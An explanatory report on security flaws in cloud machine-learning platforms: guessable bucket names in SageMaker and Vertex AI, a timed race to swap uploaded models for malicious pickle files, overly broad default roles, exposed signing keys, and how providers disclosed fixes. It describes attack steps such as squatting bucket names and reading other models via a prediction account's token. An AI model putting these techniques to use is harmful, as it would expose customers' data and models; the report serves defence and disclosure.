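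EMR, a service for processing large datasets, already had a partial defence. When AWS created the service's role for a customer, it included a condition requiring the bucket to belong to the same account, which blocked the attack. Someone at AWS had evidently thought of the problem, but AWS left this condition out of the permissions it suggested to customers who created the role themselves.

The attack worked only when a customer used a service in a region for the first time, which could take a long time. An attacker could improve the odds by claiming the victim's predictable name in every region where it was still free, then waiting. The title of Aqua's report refers to this technique. AWS had 33 regions at the time. Aqua found organisations with Glue buckets in two, three or four regions, so customers do expand into new ones.

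### What SageMaker Canvas exposed

In SageMaker, the flaw affected Canvas, a tool that lets business analysts build models without writing code. AWS created a bucket for Canvas whose name combined the word "sagemaker", the region and the account number. If an outsider had already claimed that name and opened access to the bucket, Canvas wrote the customer's imported datasets there and later read them back.

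The outsider could therefore copy the training data or change it before Canvas used it. A bank's fraud detector trained on altered data might treat certain fraudulent payments as normal. Aqua Security recorded a demonstration of the flaw but does not describe training a model on altered data or measuring the effect. It also does not claim that the Canvas flaw exposed finished models or let an attacker run code. The most serious consequences in Aqua's summary, such as taking over an account, come from the other services.

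Aqua reported the SageMaker flaw on 16 February 2024, and AWS confirmed the fix on 25 March. The fixes varied between services, but if a bucket name is already taken, AWS now generally adds a number to it or asks the customer to choose another. The first fix for CloudFormation still let an attacker block the service, and AWS did not correct that until late June.

SageMaker's Python library, which developers use to send requests from their own code, still named its default bucket with the same formula as Canvas in version 3.17.0. But the library now checks that the customer's account owns this bucket when it uploads or downloads files, as Amazon's *Source code for sagemaker.core.helper.session_helper* shows. In a comment beside the check, the developers give bucket squatting as the reason. They chose not to check other buckets so that customers could keep using buckets in other accounts. An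 outsider who claims the default name can still cause an upload to fail, but should not receive the file.

### The flaw in Vertex AI Experiments

In February 2026, Google announced the Experiments flaw, CVE-2026-2473, which affected versions 1.21.0 to 1.132.0 of the Python library for Vertex AI. In its bulletin, Google Cloud warns that outsiders could steal or poison models, but does not explain how the attack worked or who found the flaw. The warning is probably reliable even without a published test, because a provider has little reason to exaggerate such a flaw.

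The fix was probably a change in version 1.133.0, which Google released on 8 January 2026. That version began requiring customers to specify a location when they saved a model to an experiment, according to Google Cloud's *Changelog*. The entry does not mention the CVE, but the version matches and the change would have removed the guessable default. AWS had earlier made the same kind of change to Athena, its data-querying service, by requiring customers to choose their own bucket for results.

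Google rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10, according to *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The rating takes into account that the attack required certain conditions and an action by a user, which fits a squatter who must wait for a customer to save a model without naming a bucket.

Google Cloud told customers they did not need to do anything. This is hard to reconcile with OSV's *GHSA-wh2j-26j7-9728* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, which lists more than a hundred affected releases of a package that customers install themselves. A customer who kept an old release would have remained vulnerable unless Google also changed something on its own servers. On the same day, Google published a bulletin about a different flaw in the same library and did tell customers to update. Customers with an affected version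 would have been wise to update for both flaws.

### A similar flaw in model uploads

Four days after the bulletin, Google released version 1.139.0 of the library, which had a similar flaw in another function. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), a report for Unit 42, describes the flaw in that version and the next, 1.140.0. The January change to Experiments had evidently not covered every place where the library chose a bucket for the customer.

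The flaw was in the function for uploading a model from a developer's computer. The library first copied the model to a staging bucket. If the developer had not chosen a bucket, the library built the name from the project ID and the region. It created a bucket with that name if none existed, and otherwise used the existing one without checking who owned it.

Hadad found the function with the help of a large language model, which searched the library for code that creates cloud resources under names an outsider could influence or predict. This made work that had once taken days much faster. Attackers can presumably search public code the same way.

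It is unclear how long the flaw had existed. *feat* (Ark-kun, 2021), a code change that Google accepted on 1 December 2021, added automatic staging buckets to model uploads. Its example shows a bucket named after the project, so the names may have been guessable from the start, but this does not prove that the ownership check was missing then. Versions 1.141.0 to 1.143.0 were probably vulnerable too, since they came out before Google's first fix, though Hadad does not list them.

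For the attack to work, several things had to be true:

- The victim's default staging bucket did not yet exist in the region, usually because nobody in the project had used it there.
- The victim uploaded a model without choosing a staging bucket.
- The attacker had a Google Cloud project of their own and knew the victim's project ID, which is often public.

A company that had already uploaded models this way in its usual region would own that region's bucket and be safe there. New projects and companies that had just expanded to another region were more exposed. To run code, the attacker also needed the victim to deploy the model and to use a format, such as pickle, that can run code when loaded.

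### A race lasting two and a half seconds

Once the victim's model arrived in the attacker's bucket, the attacker could copy it. Replacing it was harder, because Google's service agent soon read the file into Vertex AI, and changing the file in the bucket after that had no effect.

A person could hardly have reacted in time, so Hadad set up a program to run automatically whenever a model arrived. One test run went as follows.

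| Time after the upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | The victim's library uploads the model |
| 804 milliseconds | The attacker's program detects it |
| 1,433 milliseconds | The program replaces the model with a poisoned one |
| 2,460 milliseconds | Google's service agent reads the poisoned model |

The attacker won by 1,027 milliseconds. The original file was only 601 bytes, far smaller than most useful models, and Hadad does not report timings for larger models. The attacker had much more time in Aqua's CloudFormation test, where the victim still had to fill in several pages after uploading the template.

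Like the library, the service agent accepted a bucket outside the customer's project, and it read a model from it. Google could have protected customers with old versions of the library by making the service agent reject such buckets. But that would also have broken uploads for customers who deliberately keep their models in another project, which may be why Hadad describes changes only to the library.

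The victim saw nothing wrong and deployed the model as usual. When the serving container loaded the file, the hidden program ran. Google had added safeguards and warnings about loading pickle files in version 1.140.0 of the library, but they presumably did not apply to a file that the serving container loaded.

### From one poisoned model to the others

The program obtained an access token for custom-online-prediction, the tenant-project account that Unit 42 also used in its 2024 ModeLeak research. The token had the broadest scope that Google Cloud offers, so in practice only the account's own permissions limited it.

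With this token, Hadad could read the files of other models deployed in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. The token also gave access to logs containing the names of Google's clusters and the addresses of internal container images. In the victim's own project, Hadad could list BigQuery datasets and tables and see who had access to them, but does not report reading the data inside.

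Unit 42 reported the same cross-deployment access to model files in 2024 and said that Google had fixed it. Unit 42 also looked inside the clusters and downloaded other models' serving images, neither of which Hadad describes doing. Google may have closed those routes in 2024 but left the model files readable, or it may have restricted the files at first and widened access again later. Hadad does not mention the earlier finding, so it is unclear from the 2026 report whether the earlier fix was incomplete.

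The attacker's way in was more worrying in 2026 than in ModeLeak, which required someone at the company to deploy a stranger's model. A careful team could refuse to do that. In the 2026 attack, the victim deployed a model its own team had trained, and an outsider with no access to the company's project could then copy its other deployed models. This was cross-customer access, although Hadad carried out the attack only in a test environment.

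Hadad does not report any change to what the prediction account can read. If its permissions are unchanged, anyone who gets code into a deployed model another way could reach the customer's other models.

### Random names and ownership checks

Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google gave it the highest priority and severity within five days. Google released the first fix on 31 March in version 1.144.0, which added a random value to the name of the staging bucket. The second fix, released on 15 April in version 1.148.0, added a check that the bucket belongs to the right project, which Google Cloud's *Changelog* describes as a way "to prevent bucket squatting".

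Google's two fixes, a random bucket name and an ownership check, work better together than either would alone. The random name stops an outsider from registering the bucket in advance, but only while the name stays unknown. This protection can fail, as with CloudFormation, whose random characters were impossible to guess but appeared in public code and worked in every region. The ownership check protects the files even if an outsider learns the name. With only that check, a squatter could still block uploads by taking a predictable name.

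AWS could fix Canvas on its own servers, but Google's fixes reach customers only when they update the library. A company that updated to 1.144.0 at the start of April got the random names but not the ownership check. Hadad advises developers to use version 1.148.0 or later and to choose a staging bucket themselves.

In September 2026, Google Cloud's security bulletins page listed the Experiments flaw but still had no entry for this one. Customers who rely on the bulletins might not have learned that they needed to update.

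Customers on AWS can also add a condition that limits a service's role to buckets owned by the right account. Aqua Security recommends this but warns that it can break services that need files from other accounts. Aqua also found the same mistake in many open-source projects, including scripts that check whether a bucket exists before using it. AWS customers could therefore still be exposed through other software after AWS fixed all six services.

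### Names reserved for one account

On 12 March 2026, AWS introduced a way for customers to reserve bucket names (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). A reserved name ends with the customer's account number, the region and a short fixed suffix. AWS rejects any other account's request to create a bucket with that ending, so an outsider can still work out the name but can't use it.

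Reserved names also prevent other accounts from re-creating a deleted bucket. When a customer deletes an ordinary bucket, its name becomes available again, and another account can register it and receive files meant for the old bucket. Unit 42's *The Global Namespace Risk* describes how, on several cloud providers, an attacker with enough access could delete a company's bucket and re-create it in another account to divert the company's data.

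Reserved names remove the cause of squatting, but only for buckets that use them. AWS calls them a security best practice, yet new buckets get globally shared names unless the customer chooses otherwise. The Bahrain and UAE regions do not offer reserved names. Customers cannot rename existing buckets, according to AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets*, so to switch they have to create new ones and move their data.

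Software that generates bucket names also has to adopt the reserved ending. The default bucket name in version 3.17.0 of SageMaker's library lacks it, so that bucket still depends on the ownership check. Administrators can forbid staff to create buckets without reserved names, but this would presumably also stop the library from creating its default bucket, so the company would have to supply a bucket for the library to use.

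One Cloud Please's *Bucketsquatting is (Finally) Dead* (2026) welcomes the change. It is by Ian Mckay, who first wrote about bucket squatting in 2019 and has discussed it with AWS for years. Mckay still calls the problem "dying, not dead", because the change does not protect existing buckets or published templates that use old-style names.

The other two providers have no direct equivalent, according to One Cloud Please. Azure limits storage account names to 24 characters, which leaves room for only a short random part, such as the one Azure Machine Learning adds. Google reserves bucket names that look like web domains for users who can prove they own the domain. Vertex AI's automatic staging buckets do not have domain-style names, so they still rely on the random value and the ownership check.

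## SageMaker from 2025 to September 2026: broad default roles and exposed signing keys

After its report on guessable bucket names, Aqua Security looked at what someone already inside an AWS account could do to the same buckets. Someone with broad storage permissions can list every bucket in the account instead of guessing names. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles*, which The Hacker News covered that May in *AWS Default IAM Roles* (2025), describes how SageMaker granted such permissions by default. An attacker could use them to reach other services in the same account, but not another customer's account. The same limit applies to several flaws that AWS announced in 2026, most of which exposed the keys that SageMaker's Python library used to sign files.

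### A default role that could write to every bucket

A SageMaker domain is a shared workspace with its own users, storage and settings. When customers created one through Quick Setup, AWS chose most of the configuration, including the execution role for the domain's notebooks. AWS named this role AmazonSageMaker-ExecutionRole, followed by the date and time.

The role came with AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, a ready-made policy that limits file access to buckets and files with certain words in their names. But Quick Setup also attached a policy that let the role read and write files in any bucket. The limit therefore had no effect, because a role can normally do anything that one of its policies allows.

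Aqua Security found equally broad storage access in the default roles of two other AWS services, Glue and EMR. Ray, an open-source library for distributed training, also created such a role when people used it to set up machines on AWS. Aqua wrote to the Ray project but had received no reply when it published its findings.

To test the SageMaker role, Aqua prepared a malicious model on Hugging Face and loaded it into SageMaker. A model can come with a Python file that controls how it loads and makes predictions, and SageMaker runs this file automatically. Hugging Face's own library has a setting that refuses code supplied with a model, but SageMaker ran the file even with that setting on, which could easily have misled a cautious user into feeling safe.

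The code found the buckets where Glue keeps its scripts and added a back door to them, meant to steal a Glue job's credentials the next time the job ran. According to Aqua's logs, the code changed the buckets, but Aqua does not describe a Glue job then running an altered script. The Hacker News calls the whole sequence hypothetical, but Aqua did test part of it.

Aqua also describes a possible attack in which an attacker could go from Glue to full control of the account by altering a CloudFormation template while a user with permission to create roles was deploying it. Aqua considers this more realistic for an insider.

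### Older roles kept the broad permissions

AWS told Aqua that the services were "operating as expected", but also that it had resolved the issue by changing the default roles' policies. SageMaker's default role now has access to the buckets AWS creates during setup, instead of all buckets. AWS made similar changes for Glue and EMR. It also emailed affected customers to say they needed to narrow their existing roles themselves.

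SentinelOne, a security company, reports in *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* that AWS's change to the AmazonS3FullAccess policy applies only to new SageMaker roles. Older roles keep the broad permissions until a customer edits them. The Hacker News, following the wording of AWS's statement, reports that AWS modified the policy. Because AWS maintains that policy for all customers, readers could wrongly conclude that every existing role had become safer.

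This fits with AWS's emails. A plausible reason is that Quick Setup had given each SageMaker role a custom policy, and AWS could have broken customers' running jobs by narrowing those policies without warning. But a company that set up its domain in 2024 and missed the email may still have a role that can write to every bucket.

A new SageMaker role still has broad permissions because it comes with AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. That policy allows reading and writing in buckets with "aws-glue" in their names. The Glue buckets that Aqua altered have such names, so the change Aqua demonstrated would presumably still work from a new role. Altering CloudFormation templates directly would not work, since their buckets have different names.

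SentinelOne tested other permissions in the same policy. From a notebook in one domain, it read a password-like secret belonging to another domain, because the policy allows access to any secret that has a SageMaker tag or a name starting with "AmazonSageMaker-". AWS refused a request for a secret with neither the tag nor the prefix. SentinelOne could also download container images from anywhere in the account, and found a database password in one of them. SentinelOne notes that the policy is working as intended and that AWS recommends using a narrower one.

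Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* (2024) describes how someone in one domain's notebook could create a new notebook under another domain's role. AmazonSageMakerFullAccess allowed this because it let its holder pass any role that trusts SageMaker. If the policy still allows this, a company's new, narrow role offers little protection while an old, broad one remains in the account, because someone with the new role could start a notebook under the old one.

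Administrators therefore have to find and narrow the old roles, and also restrict which roles people can pass.

### Start-up scripts and the right to assign a role

Restricting PassRole only partly solves the problem, because someone can change an existing notebook's start-up script without permission to pass its role. Grzelak, of the cloud security company Plerion, described this gap in December 2025.

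The script, which AWS calls a lifecycle configuration, can contain commands that run every time the notebook starts, according to AWS's *UpdateNotebookInstanceLifecycleConfig*. AWS also says these scripts need administrator rights on the machine.

A company might let a support engineer restart notebooks and change their settings, but not choose their roles. If one notebook has a role that can read medical records, the engineer could give it a new start-up script, which would run with access to those records. AWS would not check PassRole, because the role stays the same. In Grzelak's test, the script only reported which identity it was running under, which showed that it had the notebook's role.

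Grzelak had found the same gap in AWS's ordinary virtual machines in 2016. Grzelak's *"But without PassRole it should be fine", Lambda edition* (2026) extends the argument to Lambda, a service that runs small programs on request. In Grzelak's test, permission to change a program's settings was enough to get its role's credentials without changing the program's main code.

Grzelak told AWS about the notebook finding but published it without including a reply. Grzelak doubts that it is a vulnerability, which is reasonable because AWS documents that the script runs at every start, and somebody has to be able to maintain it. However, an administrator could follow AWS's advice on PassRole and still leave this gap, because changing a notebook's settings looks like routine maintenance. Grzelak recommends limiting who can change those settings and checking the logs for people who change and restart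 notebooks they don't normally manage.

### Why SageMaker's library signed files

Orca Security was able to replace a pipeline's code in Azure Machine Learning because the platform did not check whether the file had changed. SageMaker's Python library checked some of its files for changes, but the check relied on a signing key that AWS left exposed.

The library lets developers mark a Python function to run on AWS instead of on their own computer. It stores the function and its inputs in S3 as pickle files and starts a training job, which loads them and runs the function. Developers can also mark functions as steps in a pipeline.

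Anyone who can write to that storage could replace the files, and loading a malicious pickle can run code. To prevent this, the library signed each file using HMAC, a method that combines the file with a secret key to produce a short code:

*code = HMAC(key, file)*

The job repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the file if the result is different. An attacker who changes the file but doesn't know the key cannot produce the right code.

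This design is weak because the job needs the key to check signatures, and anyone with the key can also make them. The library passed the key to the job as an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. AWS includes these variables in a job's description, so anyone with permission to view the description could read the key. An administrator might well grant that permission widely because it appears to be read-only.

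Suppose Alice can view training jobs and write to her team's bucket, but cannot start jobs or read the customer records. She could replace a colleague's function, but the job would reject the replacement unless she had the key to sign it. The key alone would not be enough either, because she needs write access to put a forged file in the bucket. With both, she could replace the function with her own code and sign it correctly, and the colleague's job would run that code under a role that can read the records.

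### Training jobs and the developer's own computer

AWS disclosed the exposure of the key for training jobs on 2 February 2026 as CVE-2026-1777. Amazon rated the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026). Customers on version 2 of the library had to upgrade to 2.256.0, and those on version 3 to 3.2.0. AWS's *Version Lifecycle* explains that both are maintained because version 3 only became generally available in November 2025. Version 2 now receives only critical bug fixes and security updates.

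The attack could also reach the developer's computer. When a training job finishes, it stores its result in S3, and the library on the developer's computer loads it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1888* (2026), which reproduces AWS's advisory, warns that a forged result could run code on that computer. Most attacks on managed platforms run code on the provider's machines, but here an attacker could have gained access to a developer's laptop and any credentials stored on it.

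The public records of this flaw contain some mistakes. The advisory is about functions that run remotely, but NVD attributes the key to ModelBuilder, a different part of the library. The advisory's only workaround concerns certificates for downloading models, so it did not help customers who could not upgrade to protect the key. The workaround seems to belong to another flaw from the same day. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1778* (2026) describes that flaw, in which the library stopped checking certificates when it imported certain models.

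The advisory also mentions "cross-tenant" risks, but the term seems to refer to people who share a storage bucket. An attacker still needed permission to view the victim's training jobs.

### The same key in deployed models

ModelBuilder, which packages models and prepares them for deployment on SageMaker, had the same weakness. AWS announced it on 14 May in *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026). The library put the signing key in the serving container's settings, and AWS returned the key to anyone who could view the details of the model, its endpoint configuration or its entry in the model registry.

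An attacker who could also write to the model's storage could sign a malicious file and run code in the container that served predictions. The code would have the permissions of the model's execution role, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3059* (2026). The attacker could alter the model's answers and use the role to reach any other data it had access to.

This flaw, CVE-2026-8596, affected versions 2.199.0 to 2.257.1 and 3.0.0 to 3.7.1, so a customer who had upgraded in February could still be vulnerable. Versions 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 fixed it, but upgrading did not remove keys from existing models, so customers also had to rebuild every model they had made with ModelBuilder. Those who could not upgrade could recreate their models without the key in the settings.

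CVE-2026-8597, in the same bulletin, affected models that ModelBuilder had prepared for Triton, a program for serving models. The code for Triton loaded a pickle file without checking any signature, so an attacker needed only write access to the model's storage to plant a malicious one. According to Fluid Attacks' *Missing subresource integrity check In sagemaker*, that file would run on the container's next "lifecycle event", which presumably includes a restart. The affected and fixed versions are the same as for CVE-2026-8596, and customers had to rebuild their Triton models.

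The library's developers knew that the Triton check was missing. *Fix* (pravali96, 2026), a code change that a project developer proposed in March, mentions a source code note that the check still had to be written. The other serving programs already had the check. *Fix* also reports that one way of preparing models for Triton used the fixed text "dummy secret key for onnx backend" as its key, which was harmless in practice because those models contained no pickle file to sign.

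### What the May fix left unprotected

The proposal removed the exposed key by replacing HMAC with a plain hash, a fingerprint of the file that requires no key:

*hash = SHA-256(file)*

According to pravali96, AWS had already done the same for remote functions in its February fix. A plain hash detects accidental changes to a file, such as data lost during a transfer. It does not stop an attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash, because anyone can calculate the hash of a new file.

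The developer acknowledges that the new check detects accidental corruption, and says HMAC had given "a false sense of security" because people could read the key. That is true, but it is a reason to protect the key or choose a different kind of signature. Removing the key leaves no secret to steal, but it also lets an attacker get past the check without one.

AWS's *Source code for sagemaker.serve.validations.check_integrity* shows that the library checks a model file against a plain hash in a separate metadata file. The check presumably provides no protection against an attacker who can write to both files, and that attacker no longer needs permission to view the model's settings. A customer who read in the May bulletin that AWS had fixed the "integrity verification" issues might expect stronger protection.

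The most important way to protect these models is therefore to control who can write to their storage. AWS recommends restricting that access, but only in addition to upgrading or until customers upgrade.

### Pipelines and public-key signatures

On 1 September, AWS announced that the library had also stored a signing key in pipeline definitions. AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) says that someone with permission to view a definition and overwrite the stored functions could run code in another user's pipeline. It says the attack works only between users of the same AWS account.

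This time AWS replaced HMAC in version 3 with ECDSA, a public-key signature scheme. The private key makes signatures and stays on the developer's computer, while the public key can only check them. The pipeline definition now contains the public key, so Alice can still read it but cannot use it to sign a forged function. Someone with permission to edit the definition could presumably substitute their own public key, but they could already change what the pipeline runs.

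Version 3 customers had to upgrade to 3.11.0. They also had to update existing pipelines with steps created from marked functions, because the old definitions still contained the secret key. Developers who only ran single functions remotely just had to upgrade, since each run starts a new job.

Sources disagree about when the problem began in version 3. AWS lists every release before 3.11.0 as affected, but Mend.io's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) lists only those from 3.5.0 onward. If Mend.io is right, a secret key returned to the library after AWS had removed one in February. Upgrading to 3.11.0 is the safe choice either way.

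For version 2, AWS lists the fix as 2.256.0, the February release that removed the key from training jobs. AWS says this release removes the stored key entirely but does not mention public-key signatures. Version 2 therefore appears to rely on a plain hash for these functions, which is a good reason for customers to move to version 3.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Permissions an attacker needed | What customers had to do |
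|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1777, training jobs | Before 2.256.0; version 3 before 3.2.0 | View the job's details and write to its output storage | Upgrade |
| CVE-2026-8596, models and endpoints | 2.199.0 to 2.257.1; 3.0.0 to 3.7.1 | View the model's or endpoint's details and write to the model's storage | Upgrade and rebuild models made with ModelBuilder |
| CVE-2026-8597, Triton models | 2.199.0 to 2.257.1; 3.0.0 to 3.7.1 | Write to the model's storage | Upgrade and rebuild Triton models made with ModelBuilder |
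| CVE-2026-83551, pipelines | Before 2.256.0; version 3 before 3.11.0 | View the pipeline's definition and overwrite its stored functions | Upgrade and update existing pipelines |

Public-key signatures protect only what the developer sends to AWS. AWS's *sagemaker.core.remote_function.core.serialization* says that jobs don't sign what they send back, and that the library checks results and error messages with a plain hash. Someone who can write to a job's output storage may therefore still be able to plant a malicious result for the developer's computer to load, one of the dangers described in the February advisory. To sign its results, each job would need its own private key, and the developer's computer would need a reliable way to get the matching public key.

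Customers who cannot upgrade can give each user a separate storage location for these files, as AWS recommends for the pipeline flaw. This helps only if other users cannot write there.

### Who could have used the exposed keys

Many SageMaker users probably had both permissions. The AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy allows most SageMaker requests and lets a user write to buckets with "sagemaker" in their names, which include the library's default bucket. So two teams that shared an account and accepted the defaults could probably have read each other's keys and replaced each other's files.

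But people with that policy may not have needed the keys, because they could start a notebook or job under the other team's role, as Palo Alto Networks had described. The exposed keys were more useful to an attacker in accounts where administrators had restricted PassRole but let people view jobs and write to a shared bucket. Those administrators had followed AWS's advice, and the signature was supposed to protect them from this kind of tampering.

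## How the flaws were recorded and fixed, and whether attackers used them

AWS gave each of the exposed signing keys a CVE number and told customers which version of the library to install. Many of the other disclosures, including some with worse consequences, have no CVE number. A dash in the table means the published accounts of a flaw give no number.

| Published | Platform and flaw | Access needed at the start | Furthest access shown | Provider's classification | CVE | Who had to act |
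|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 | SageMaker, notebook web domain | A notebook of one's own, and a victim who clicked | Another customer's notebook and its role | Fixed as a flaw | — | AWS |
| Feb 2023 | Azure, keys in logs | Permission to read a machine's logs | The workspace's storage account | "Important" | CVE-2023-23382 | Microsoft, and customers with old machines |
| Aug 2023 | Azure, identity certificate | High privileges on one machine | Identity tokens and storage keys from outside Azure | Low severity | — | Microsoft |
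| July 2024 | SAP AI Core | A basic customer account | Administrator rights over a cluster shared by customers | Fixed as a flaw | — | SAP |
| Aug 2024 | SageMaker Canvas, bucket name | The victim's account number | Reading and changing imported datasets | Fixed as a flaw | — | AWS |
| Nov 2024 | Vertex AI, training jobs | Permission to create jobs | All buckets and data tables in the project | Fixed, according to Unit 42; broad access now documented | — | Google; customers still have to limit who creates jobs |
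| Nov 2024 | Vertex AI, poisoned model | None, but someone had to deploy the model | The customer's other deployed models and adapters | Fixed as a flaw | — | Google |
| May 2025 | SageMaker, default roles | Code running under a default role | Altered scripts belonging to another service | "Operating as expected", but narrowed | — | AWS for new roles, customers for old ones |
| July 2025 | Azure, pipeline scripts | Write access to storage | Owner of the subscription | Intended | — | Microsoft changed pipelines; customers limit storage access |
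| July 2025 | Azure, three authorization and authentication flaws | An account, in two cases with few or unspecified privileges | Not published | Vulnerabilities | CVE-2025-49746, CVE-2025-49747, CVE-2025-47995 | Microsoft |
| Jan 2026 | Vertex AI, Ray clusters | A read-only role | Reading and writing the project's buckets and tables | "Working as intended" | — | Customers |
| Feb 2026 | Vertex AI Experiments, bucket name | None | Other customers' models, according to Google | High severity | CVE-2026-2473 | Nobody, according to Google |
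| Feb–Sept 2026 | SageMaker library, signing keys | Permission to view jobs, models or pipelines and write to storage | Code running under another user's role, according to AWS | Vulnerabilities | CVE-2026-1777, CVE-2026-8596, CVE-2026-83551 | Customers |
| Mar 2026 | Vertex AI, malicious AI agent | None, but someone had to deploy the agent | Reading every bucket in the project | Documented; default kept | — | Customers |
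| June 2026 | Vertex AI, model uploads | The victim's project ID | The victim's other deployed models | Highest severity | — | Customers |

### Who had to apply the fix

When the faulty code ran only on the provider's machines, one change protected every customer. SC Media's *Critical vulnerabilities in 6 AWS services disclosed at Black Hat USA* (2024) reports that AWS said "no customer action is required" for the Canvas flaw and the related ones in five other services. Customers could not speed up this kind of fix or check it afterwards. SAP took almost four months to fix everything Wiz had found, and Microsoft took about nine months to stop the Azure certificate from working elsewhere.

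Google was faster with the flaw in model uploads, releasing the first fix 26 days after Hadad reported it and the second 15 days later. But the flaw was in a library that customers install, so each release protected only those who updated. The Hacker News (2026) advises looking for old versions in notebooks, automated build jobs and training pipelines, as well as in production. A large company could easily have dozens of copies, some inside container images that nobody has rebuilt for months.

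Updating the software is not always enough. Debian's *CVE-2026-8596*, an entry in the Linux distribution's list of security flaws, repeats the instruction to rebuild models made with the old version of SageMaker's library. If a company updated the library but left its old models running, the signing key would still be in those models' settings, and a scan of installed software would miss it.

Azure's compute instances were an awkward mixture, because Microsoft supplied the software but an old machine could stay vulnerable until the customer acted.

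Defaults last longest when the provider considers them intended, because they remain until a customer changes them. When a provider narrows a default, it often leaves the weaker rule in place for existing users, as AWS did with SageMaker's roles. Google made a similar choice in October 2026 for Application Integration, a service that connects business programs. Google Cloud says that after fixing a flaw that let users impersonate a service account, it began to require the actAs permission for new integrations but exempted existing ones.

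It is not always easy to tell a flaw from an intended default. In June and July 2026, Google Cloud announced fixes to Cloud Build and Developer Connect, two services for software developers. When some of their connections needed a stored secret, the services had checked only whether the service agent could read it. They now also check the person making the request. Google called this a privilege escalation vulnerability, though it rated the severity low in one service and medium in the other.

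That is a confused deputy much like the one in Vertex AI, where Google kept the default. The difference may have a practical reason. Cloud Build can identify which secret a request refers to and check the person's access to it, but Vertex AI cannot determine in advance which files a training script will open. It could still require permission to use the service agent before starting the job. The difficulty also does not explain why a Viewer should get a shell on a Ray cluster.

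### When a flaw in a hosted service gets a number

The CVE system works best for software that people install. A CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw, and a scanner can compare the affected versions with those installed on a company's machines. Customers usually can't see or update the version of a hosted service, so for years providers saw little point in numbering its flaws.

Microsoft followed that reasoning. Its *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022) says the company assigned CVEs to cloud flaws when it had a specific message about something customers or the industry needed to do.

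Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024, saying in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in cloud services whether or not customers had to act. The CVE programme had recently changed its rules too. Under the new rules, a company should publish a flaw and give it a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, *or* if other people need to act or assess their risk. Microsoft points out that the "or" means a serious flaw now qualifies even after the provider has fixed it for everyone. The label "exclusively-hosted-service" marks entries that need no action, so administrators can filter them out.

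This makes it risky to compare CVE counts over time. In 2025 and 2026, Azure Machine Learning received several CVE numbers for flaws that Microsoft had already fixed on its own servers. Under its older policy, Microsoft might have published nothing about them. The researchers mention no CVE number for the Azure certificate flaw, which Microsoft finished fixing in January 2024. The increase in CVEs may therefore reflect Microsoft's record-keeping more than the security of its platform.

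Microsoft also seems to publish more than it promised, since one of the Azure flaws from July 2025 scored only 6.5 out of 10. In May 2026 it was still issuing CVEs for cloud flaws that needed no customer action, according to the security blog Security Point Break (2026). However, Microsoft's undated guide *Understanding Service Health communications for Azure vulnerabilities* still connects CVEs with customer action, so someone who relies on it could waste time looking for an update that doesn't exist.

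Google adopted a similar policy in late 2024. As Kovacs reports in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, Google Cloud said it would assign CVEs to critical flaws even when customers had nothing to install, and publish them on its bulletins page with the same label.

AWS has a broader but vaguer rule. It says on its vulnerability management page that it uses both bulletins and CVEs for vulnerabilities with "actual or potential customer impact". Almost any flaw in a cloud service could affect customers, so the rule's scope depends largely on how AWS applies the phrase. The page is undated and describes no change in 2024. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, the company notifies the public through security bulletins, which link to outside researchers' reports when AWS considers them relevant.

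The provider usually writes the official record of its own flaw. Microsoft can assign CVE numbers itself, and GCVE lists Amazon as the assigner of CVE-2026-8596. This is sensible because the provider knows its software best. But other databases copy much of the text, so several entries that agree about a flaw may all depend on one paragraph from the company responsible for it.

### What Google's bulletins leave out

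In September 2026, the Vertex AI page of Google Cloud's bulletins had four entries. Two, from February 2026, covered the Experiments flaw and a cross-site scripting flaw in the tool that displays model evaluations. The other two, from October 2023, covered flaws in open-source software that Google included in its ready-made images. In one of these, Google told customers with deployed models that a flaw in TorchServe, a program for serving models, did not affect them.

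Google's bulletins don't include ModeLeak, although it exposed every model a customer had deployed. Google may have fixed it before the new CVE policy began, which would explain why it has no CVE number, but Google had already posted a bulletin on TorchServe that required no action from most readers.

The page also omits flaws that Google's own researchers found in Vertex AI. Venables (2024), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, says that Google assigned a team to the platform before launching its Gemini models in 2023, and that the team found and fixed previously unknown vulnerabilities. The team then found similar vulnerabilities in how another large cloud provider tuned models, and reported them to that provider. Google published the details on a separate blog for security researchers.

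Venables, who was then Google Cloud's head of security, used the case to argue that AI companies should publish such findings even after fixing the flaws, because otherwise the same mistakes can remain on other platforms. The second provider's flaws are good evidence for this. They are also a reason to expect more from Google's bulletins, since a customer who reads only those would not know about ModeLeak or the flaws Google found itself.

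The apparent lack of a CVE entry for the model-upload flaw is harder to explain. Google gave the flaw the highest severity and customers had to update, so it seems to meet both of the CVE programme's conditions. The Hacker News found no CVE number for it in June 2026, and Google Cloud's general list still had no bulletin about it on 28 October. Google did publish a bulletin in June about another flaw involving bucket names, which let an attacker re-create a bucket used by its logging service and receive a customer's logs. Without a CVE entry for the upload flaw, a scanner that searches for known vulnerabilities may not flag the affected library.

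Bulletins can also arrive long after the fix. Google Cloud fixed a flaw in Integration Connectors on 11 December 2025 and announced it on 4 September 2026, almost nine months later. The flaw could have let a logged-in attacker take over a customer project. Another flaw, in a service that moves data into BigQuery, could have given an attacker more privileges in a tenant project. Google fixed it on 1 May 2026 and announced it on 26 August. Waiting to announce a flaw until it is fixed protects customers, but a customer who learns of it months after the fix may no longer have the logs needed to look for an attack.

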